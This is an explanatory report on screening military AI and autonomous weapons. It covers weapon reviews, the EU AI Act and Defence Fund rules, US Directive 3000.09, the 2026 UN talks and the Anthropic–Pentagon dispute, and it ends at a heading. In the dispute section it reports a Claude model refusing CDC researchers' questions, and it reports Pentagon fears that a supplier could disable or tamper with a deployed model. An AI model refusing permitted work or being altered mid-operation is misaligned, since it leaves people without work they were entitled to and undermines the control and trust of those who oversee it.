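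The article does not require a particular method, an independent reviewer or publication of the results. States often keep the results secret, so outsiders can't easily tell a thorough review from a brief memo. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a program that only recommends targets, which a state could treat as part of a "method of warfare" or as ordinary office software. A bad recommendation can lead to the same deaths however the state classifies the program, so a buyer has good reason to request a review in either case.

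States have not agreed on when a software update requires a new weapon review. An update can change which objects the drone recognises without changing its hardware, so last year's review may no longer describe the weapon accurately. At a September 2026 meeting, France and the United States both named reviews of modified systems as an unresolved issue, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Until states agree on a rule, an organisation can set its own triggers for a new review, such as a new target class, a new environment or a measurable change in error rates.

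Reviewers are also under pressure to work quickly. In its 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon set the general ten-day limit and told the services to share completed reviews, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Sharing saves work if two bases use the same jammer in the same way, but it is riskier if one base is in a desert and the other is beside an airport, because whether the use is legal depends partly on who is nearby.

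### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems when an organisation, public or private, markets, supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Part of the reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the context of lethal force. An exempt weapon must still comply with the rules of war.

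The word "exclusively" means that a product with both military and civilian purposes still falls within the Act. Suppose a firm sells an image classifier to an army for finding vehicles and to a roads agency for counting traffic. The firm has to meet whatever duties apply to that kind of system, but the army's own military use is exempt. If the firm had sold the classifier only to the roads agency and the army later adopted it, the army's use would still be exempt and the civilian product would still be covered.

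The Act also applies when a military system is used for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, as when the army lends a reconnaissance drone to a civilian rescue service for a week after a flood. Under the preamble, the organisation using the system for the new purpose is responsible for compliance, unless the system already complies. The rescue service is unlikely to have the training data or test records it would need, so it should request them before borrowing the drone.

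The Act's military exclusion does not cover law enforcement. A camera system that warns police officers about armed suspects is within the Act's scope, although some police work may come close to the exempt category of national security. A system within scope is not necessarily high-risk, so the screener still has to determine which of the Act's categories the use belongs to and when the duties for that category begin.

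On a screening form, asking whether the AI Act applies is a poor substitute for asking whether the system has a military or lethal use, because the Act exempts an army drone that can kill people but covers a harmless traffic counter.

### The European Defence Fund's condition

The European Defence Fund, which has a budget of roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, pays for joint defence research and development in the EU. Its regulation bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. It also bars funding for products and technologies that international law prohibits. Applicants submit an ethics self-assessment, which the European Commission screens.

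The funding bar covers only strikes against humans, so a weapon that intercepts missiles without human control can still receive money. The regulation also allows funding for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. A project to detect and jam autonomous attack drones would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a countermeasure that itself kills people would, and describing it as "defensive" may not be enough.

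The road-search drone shows how much the regulation leaves to interpretation. Its software looks for tanks, which usually have crews, so an applicant could describe the attack as a strike on a vehicle and a critic could describe it as a strike on the people inside. The word "possibility" is also open to dispute, because a drone with an approval mode offers the possibility of human control even if it also has an area-search mode that nobody supervises. The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, so it is unclear whether the limits a commander sets before launch are enough.

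A cautious applicant would base its answers on the weapon's most autonomous mode and state what happens when the radio link fails. The rule limits only what the Fund pays for, so a company that cannot meet the condition may still build the weapon with national or private money.

### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

In the United States, any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the Pentagon's senior review. The review has two stages, and no official can approve the weapon alone.

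In the first stage, before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They check whether the design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement, respects the intended limits on time and area, and reduces the risk of unintended attacks. Much of the evidence at this point consists of plans. The developers need a plan for realistic testing, including against an adversary's countermeasures, and a preliminary legal review.

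The second stage comes just before the weapon goes to military units. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials now look for demonstrated results instead of plans. These include test results, adequate training, controls that trained operators can understand, and a completed legal review. Separating the two stages is sensible because a good design can still produce a weapon whose crews misread the screen. A weapon that passed both stages needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or environment later change substantially.

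The directive exempts several kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons without any autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, if they select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a jammer that disables drones.

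The drone with area search needs the senior review, while a version with only manual selection and approval does not. A ship's automatic gun is exempt if sailors supervise it and it fires at incoming missiles, but the same gun would need a review if its makers programmed it to fire at swimmers. These results follow from facts in a screening file: the weapon's modes, the type of target, the operator's role and the weapon's effects.

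In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review's requirements, except for the legal review. Urgency may therefore speed up or remove a policy check, but it does not change the law. The waiver is still broad. An approving official who wants to understand a weapon that received one should ask which of the first-stage and second-stage findings exist anyway, since test reports may be available even if no one was required to review them.

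### The overdue update

Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the memorandum ordering the rewrite. The Pentagon had apparently not published a new text by early December, three months after the deadline, so an applicant should ask the department whether it has issued internal guidance.

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and field more of these weapons. A memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the new Autonomous Warfare Command to be able to begin operating, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army wants to speed up fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year. More weapons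 could go to the three senior officials for review if the new directive keeps today's triggers, but those weapons could go through ordinary procurement if it widens the exemptions.

### The Senate committee's proposal

On 10 June, five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy act that would write many of these requirements into law. The department can rewrite its own directive, but it would need Congress to change any requirement set by the act.

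Liang describes a framework that endorses autonomous weapons and calls for the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The framework would turn the existing review process into law and specify what human judgement requires. Covered systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

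These provisions address this screen's questions more directly than the 2023 directive does, but the summary of the bill does not specify when the operator must be able to intervene. Requiring this ability until impact would rule out many weapons that work without a radio link, while requiring only the ability to abort before launch would add little. A supplier can prepare for either reading by recording the last moment at which a person can stop the system in each mode.

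The draft would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to verify that the systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office could lack the staff to do the testing the law would require.

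The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It orders an update of the directive to address many of the same issues. Liang attributes the wave of bills to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including a January order requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. As of October, the two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so a contract that cites the Senate's rules as current law would be wrong.

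### What the UN expert group agreed in 2026

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, whose Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The report sets out "elements of an instrument", meaning components of a possible agreement, and leaves open whether that agreement would be binding.

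The elements include a definition, which the diplomats call a characterisation. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* described weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters, or if someone can use it without killing anyone. The drone's area-search mode would meet this definition, even though the operator enters the road and the word "tank".

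The December wording of the definition was not final. The chair was still suggesting changes on 31 August, according to the group's document list, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). An organisation that wants to quote the agreed definition should take it from the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The report affirms that complying with international law requires "control and human judgment". Earlier drafts said "human judgement and control". Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise it directly or indirectly. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander could meet the requirement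 by setting good limits before launch, and a drone without a radio link would not automatically fail it.

The text is weaker on deactivation. The chair's summary of the report mentions human control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but no separate duty to be able to switch off a weapon in use. In its 2023 report, the group had asked states to limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation when necessary, but such limits do not let an operator call off a particular attack. A buyer that needs an abort command should specify one rather than rely on a supplier's reference to the UN text.

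The report changed considerably in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening it. The final version omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

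The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. According to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than requiring the weapon to be predictable and reliable, because an operator can understand that a drone's software mistakes one tractor in five for a tank. The screener should ask for both the error rate and evidence that the operator knows it.

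### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva in November and gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028, it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or a political commitment.

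The group now has to produce an instrument, so the outcome goes further than another round of open discussion, but it falls short of the UN secretary-general's goal of a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate's focus on applying existing law seems closer to what the United States requested than to the new prohibitions that many other states wanted.

Support for binding rules was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention. During the conference, it counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations. These figures measure support for different steps in different bodies, so they do not show how support changed over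 time. A majority could not decide the matter in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus and a single party can block a proposal.

### The arguments for and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. The groups also argue against delay, because armies will find it harder to give up weapons they have already built into their plans. Austria adds that without common rules, each country may interpret the law differently.

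The ICRC agrees that states need a binding instrument and proposes two limits missing from the experts' text. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or that have a target profile representing people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the technology.

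The second proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Its counterexample is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. A drone with "bus" on its target list may strike after the soldiers have left. Tanks rarely become civilian objects, so a target list that names them stays accurate for longer. This proposal is the most practical for a screener, who can check a target list for people and ordinary objects without waiting for a treaty.

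Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. At the September meeting, its delegate said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how humans control them. The delegate gave no figures for the advantages or the reduction in harm. A complete ban could lead to more deaths if these weapons hit the right targets more often than soldiers do, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow autonomous attacks on military equipment. If each state defines human control for itself, others will find it difficult to say that a state has failed to exercise it.

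The United States has also opposed new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. In September, the United States praised the experts' definition and their work on human judgement. It said states needed several more years to clarify how existing rules apply, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and proposed that they voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

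The American argument is right that a weapon nobody can direct at a military target is already unlawful, and that a commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming software. It is less useful to someone who has to approve a particular drone. The existing rules do not specify how many minutes the drone may search, how old its target data may be or how often its software may be wrong, so two careful lawyers could reach different answers. More expert work could narrow those differences without a treaty, but voluntary exchanges would do so only if states shared test results and legal reviews, which most now keep secret.

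If the talks stall again in 2028, supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines was also made outside the convention. Most of the world's states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and several countries near Russia have recently withdrawn. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way would bind only the states that joined it, and a supplier in one of them might have to stop making certain modes.

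## Can a supplier hold a military customer to the answers?

A supplier may screen a system carefully, record that it will run only in semi-autonomous modes, and sell it to an army that later uses it differently. The supplier's options then depend largely on where the software runs. The best evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the lawsuits documented what the company could see and control.

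### Seven means of control

A usage policy is the supplier's list of permitted and forbidden uses. It is easy to write, but it works only if customers follow it. A contract term gives the same rule legal force, so the supplier can terminate the contract or claim damages if the customer breaks it. The supplier must first discover the breach and prove it, and the evidence may be classified.

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, which builds the refusal into every copy. It can also put a separate filter in front of the model, but whoever runs the computers can remove that filter. Trained refusals are crude, because a request to rank vehicles in a photograph usually contains nothing to show whether an analyst or an armed drone will act on the ranking.

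If the model runs in the supplier's own cloud, the supplier can monitor requests and suspend an account. Supplier staff at the customer's site may notice uses that don't appear in the logs, but they see only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules may forbid them to tell their employer. The supplier can also stop providing support, access or new versions.

| Means | On a classified network | Inside another company's product | On a weapon without a connection |
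|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Applies, but the supplier may not see the use | Reaches the army only if the other company passes it on | Applies on paper |
| Contract terms | Enforceable if the supplier can get evidence | Usually enforceable against the other company only | Evidence comes after the attack, if at all |
| Trained refusals | Remain unless the customer retrains the model | Remain, but the product may hide the purpose of a request | Remain, but the model knows little about the situation |
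| Cloud access | Lost if someone else runs the servers | Belongs to whoever hosts the product | None |
| Monitoring | Only what the customer shares | Only what the other company shares | Only logs that someone recovers later |
| Staff on site | See what the customer allows | Often work for the other company | None during the mission |
| Withdrawal | Stops new versions, while the installed copy keeps running | May cut off the other company's future supply | No effect on delivered weapons |

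A supplier could regain some control with a licence that expires unless the supplier renews it, which would work even on a drone without a radio. But the supplier would not know whether the drone was protecting troops on the day the licence ran out, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum forbids such an arrangement without the government's approval. A supplier also can't abort a dive that lasts eight seconds. In a shutdown, it can realistically warn the customer about a fault and supply a corrected version, while the customer's own personnel ground the fleet.

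### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Most of the facts of the Anthropic dispute appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

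By January 2026, the terms for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

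Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address". He said Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

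Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that terms stricter than the law would give Anthropic an "operational veto". He also wrote that the company could disable or alter the model during a war, that it had become hostile in the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since a commander facing an incoming missile has no time to call a software company. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

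The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who would set the limits. According to WFMD, a local radio station, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented little that the Pentagon planned to do.

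On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

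### Two laws, two results

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The statute at issue in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In August, she ruled that stubborn bargaining did not make Anthropic an adversary, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

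The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the law covers manipulation by "any person". On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military procurement during a war. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

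The majority held that the statute does not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge would have required it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence behind the decision: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms.

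Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive was talking with a software vendor and questioned a use of Claude. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

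The majority's underlying concern is still reasonable, because an unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The Pentagon could test each model for such refusals before deploying it. These two incidents are a better argument for more testing than for a ban, although the majority accepted that the Pentagon had no less restrictive option.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably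 agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided on the request by the end of November.

For now, one designation is blocked and the other is in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to identify direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology in their work. According to Mondaq, they don't have to remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

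Michael said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a broader description than the two restrictions in the California record.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

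The evidence in the California case indicates that after Anthropic delivered Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies on the Pentagon's systems or read users' prompts. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before they replace the old one.

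Most of these details come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government was well placed to contradict him and did not. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's later filings focused on the possibility that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version. In the Washington case, the government also dropped the claim of manipulation after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

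A risk remains, though other suppliers pose it too. Judge Lin accepted that many technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The appeals court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory provide updates. These findings concern Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, so they do not show what a company can do to a model it runs in its own cloud.

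The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage Claude also shows that it could not enforce its restrictions. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the safeguard could not block anything. The court record describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon that selected its own targets, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the Pentagon, a partner company, a leak or the news.

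### What OpenAI and Google promised

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The quoted part permits using the system for "all lawful purposes", but forbids using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

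That condition means the clause prohibits little. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgement, and a lawyer could argue that it never requires "human control". The extract cites the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI says that later policy changes will not loosen the agreement. This would protect the clause if the directive were weakened, but it doesn't make the 2023 text any stricter.

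OpenAI's technical commitments are stronger. It said the model would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would operate the safety filters, and company staff with security clearances would be involved. A drone searching a road without a radio link could not use a cloud-only model, but a connected targeting program could, and it might pass its choice of target to a weapon. Days later, after criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, so incidental collection would probably not be a breach.

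Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a press article in the California court record. He was writing about a competitor that had just won the work his company was losing. His criticism applies more to the contract clause than to the cloud restriction, which at least limits where the model can run.

In its 2018 *AI Principles*, adopted after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed that pledge in February 2025. In the new text, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

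The old wording could have stopped Google from building a targeting program, but it would have allowed a general-purpose model because injuring people is not such a model's main purpose. The new wording excludes no particular product. Google could make the change alone because the pledge was a company policy, whereas OpenAI and the Pentagon would normally both have to agree to change a contract clause.

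| Commitment | Screening answer it fixes | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Autonomy: Claude will not run a lethal, fully autonomous mode | The Pentagon or a partner company |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans | None of the four, though it limits the declared use | The Pentagon, its inspectors or Congress |
| OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons | Oversight, only where existing rules require human control | The Pentagon, and OpenAI's staff if they see the use |
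| OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | Autonomy, in part: no copy aboard an unconnected weapon | OpenAI, while it can inspect where the model runs |
| Google's 2018 pledge | Military or lethal use: no products made mainly to injure people | Google's employees |
| Google's 2025 principles | None | Hard for anyone to prove a breach |
| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule | None | The Pentagon's lawyers and inspectors, or a court |

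None of these commitments establishes who can shut a weapon down, so a buyer or investor who sees such a commitment in a supplier's file still needs the usual evidence on shutdown.

### Should a company restrict lawful operations?

The Pentagon objects partly on democratic grounds, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, objects on the more practical ground that operations become uncertain when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An army with fifty suppliers might have to check each one's moral rules before an operation.

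Suppliers can reply that they are free to choose what they sell. A firm that declines to make landmines does not overrule the defence ministry, which can buy them elsewhere or make its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor.

This reply is convincing when the supplier states its condition before the sale and the customer has good alternatives. It is weaker if every leading developer imposes the same condition, because the companies would then be setting military policy together. It fails if a supplier changes its terms during an operation. The Pentagon feared this, but Anthropic had kept its two restrictions throughout and could not interfere with the installed model.

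Suppliers also know things about their products that customers don't. A crane maker may refuse to certify a crane for ten tonnes, and nobody regards that as a political veto. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons rested largely on this kind of knowledge, and the Pentagon could have tested it by measuring Claude's errors in a realistic exercise. AP quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that humans need confidence that AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". He was describing a future in which AI determines what to hit. Reliability therefore matters to commanders who favour the technology as well as to its makers.

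Anthropic's objection to surveillance was less technical and depended largely on the view that existing law is inadequate. Elected legislators have a better claim than a company to decide whether the law is adequate. Anthropic could still refuse to take part, as it could refuse any other work, but it would be wrong to present the refusal as an engineering limit.

A supplier should therefore separate limits based on reliability from limits based on values in its contract. For a reliability limit, it can specify the test result that would lift it, such as an error rate below a stated figure in jammed conditions. It can also state that no test result will change the limits based on values, so that the customer can choose another supplier before depending on the product.

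Enforcing either kind can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic is a party to the case, but an article in National Law Review also says the government could use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A small company that earns most of its income from one ministry may never enforce its restrictions, even if it was sincere when it wrote them.

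### What a buyer can require

A military buyer can write the screening answers into its own requirements, so that they don't depend on the supplier's leverage. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, identify two stages where this matters most. The first is before inviting bids, when the military should turn its principles into explicit requirements that it can test and put in a contract. The second is the contract itself, which determines what the supplier has to deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures.

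The study recommends that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. It also finds that buyers need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. For the drone that searches a road for tanks, such requirements might include the following:

- In every mode, the drone attacks only a vehicle that an operator has approved, including after someone cuts the radio link.
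- An abort command takes effect within three seconds in at least 95 percent of test runs with a degraded link.
- The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any update that adds or unlocks a mode, and the buyer repeats the tests before installing it.

Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that buyers may lack the technical knowledge to question a supplier, that companies may treat test data as a trade secret, and that AI products keep changing after the contract is signed. They also found it difficult to establish how states apply their principles in faster procurement. Their evidence comes from documents, interviews and a closed workshop, so it is a better guide to what procurement could achieve than to what it has achieved. They exclude logistics software from their definition of military AI, so their recommendations would not cover fuel-planning software until someone connected it to targeting.

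Most of these requirements protect the customer from the supplier, so a supplier that wants protection from the customer has to negotiate for it. It can ask the customer to give notice of any new use, keep logs for a fixed period, and let an inspector with security clearance compare those logs with the agreed modes. To keep the operation secret, the inspector could tell the supplier only whether the customer had kept to the terms. This would address the main weakness in Anthropic's position, which was that its contract limited use but the company could not see how its system was being used. A government that insists on "any lawful use" is unlikely to agree, but others might.

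### Keeping models replaceable

A military can reduce its dependence on any one supplier by keeping models replaceable. It would connect each model through a standard interface, keep its own test cases, and have a second model approved before it needs one. If a supplier refused a use or went bankrupt, the military could switch without halting operations.

Replacing a model still takes time. The Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A new model may take only minutes to install, but it makes different mistakes. Reviewers who have learned that the old model confuses tractors with tanks may not notice that the new one overlooks school buses, so the buyer has to repeat the planted-error tests with the same staff.

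If a military customer could easily replace a supplier's model, the supplier's refusal of a use would be less likely to leave troops without a working system. The refusal would also be easier to ignore, because a customer that can change models in a week can choose the supplier with the fewest conditions. A supplier that wants to keep the contract would therefore have a reason to set fewer conditions.

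## How do the answers combine into a classification?

The decision table below gives one of four outcomes for a system, depending on the screener's answers to all four questions. The table is a synthesis, not an official standard, and an organisation could reasonably choose stricter or looser conditions. The closest official model is the US directive's flow chart, which Breaking Defense describes as a full page of go/no-go decisions. However, the flow chart covers only the senior review and is of little use to a company deciding whether to sell targeting software.

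In an ordinary review, the system goes through the organisation's usual checks on safety, security and cost. In an enhanced review, specialists look for the missing evidence, and nobody uses the system in operations until they finish. Conditional approval allows named users to operate the system in named modes and places until a set date. Refusal means the organisation will not build, buy, fund or supply this version, although the applicant can submit a different one.

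| Lethal use | Autonomy limits, shutdown and oversight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any answers | Ordinary review |
| Unknown | Any answers | Enhanced review |
| Yes | At least one condition not met | Refusal |
| Yes | No condition failed, but at least one answer unknown | Enhanced review |
| Yes | All three conditions met, fully or within stated limits | Conditional approval |

If a law or funding rule forbids the system, the organisation refuses it without consulting the table. Otherwise, the screener applies the table to each operating mode. One unacceptable mode makes the whole system unacceptable unless the applicant removes that mode from the product. Locking the mode is not enough.

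A military use doesn't change the outcome unless it is also lethal. The screener should still record it, because military software is more likely than civilian software to acquire a lethal use later. For semi-autonomous weapons, the table is stricter than US policy. It requires conditional approval because the safety of these weapons depends on operators who may approve targets by reflex.

### What each answer needs

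| Question | Required answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal use | For a "no": the system does not identify, rank or locate targets, recommend weapons for them or command weapons | Sample outputs, a list of connected systems, the users and their tasks |
| Autonomy limits | A person selects every target, or the machine selects only military equipment and enforces limits on time and area | A list of modes and a demonstration of each, including with the radio link cut |
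| Shutdown | Designated people can stop an attack before the harm is irreversible, and the system stops selecting targets if it loses contact | Timed tests, a duty roster and a test of the fallback state |
| Oversight | The people who approve attacks or launches catch an agreed share of planted errors at a realistic pace | Test scores, decision logs and the standing orders on refusing a target |

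A condition is met within limits if it holds only partly and the organisation can justify accepting the shortfall. For example, a missile that nobody can recall may qualify if it reaches an approved target in 20 seconds, because little is likely to change in that time. This category could become a loophole, so the screener should write down what harm remains possible, who accepted that risk, and which limit on use makes it tolerable.

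For a fully autonomous mode, the buyer or an independent tester should have watched the tests. A supplier's own summary leaves the answer unknown.

### Why "unknown" cannot count as a pass

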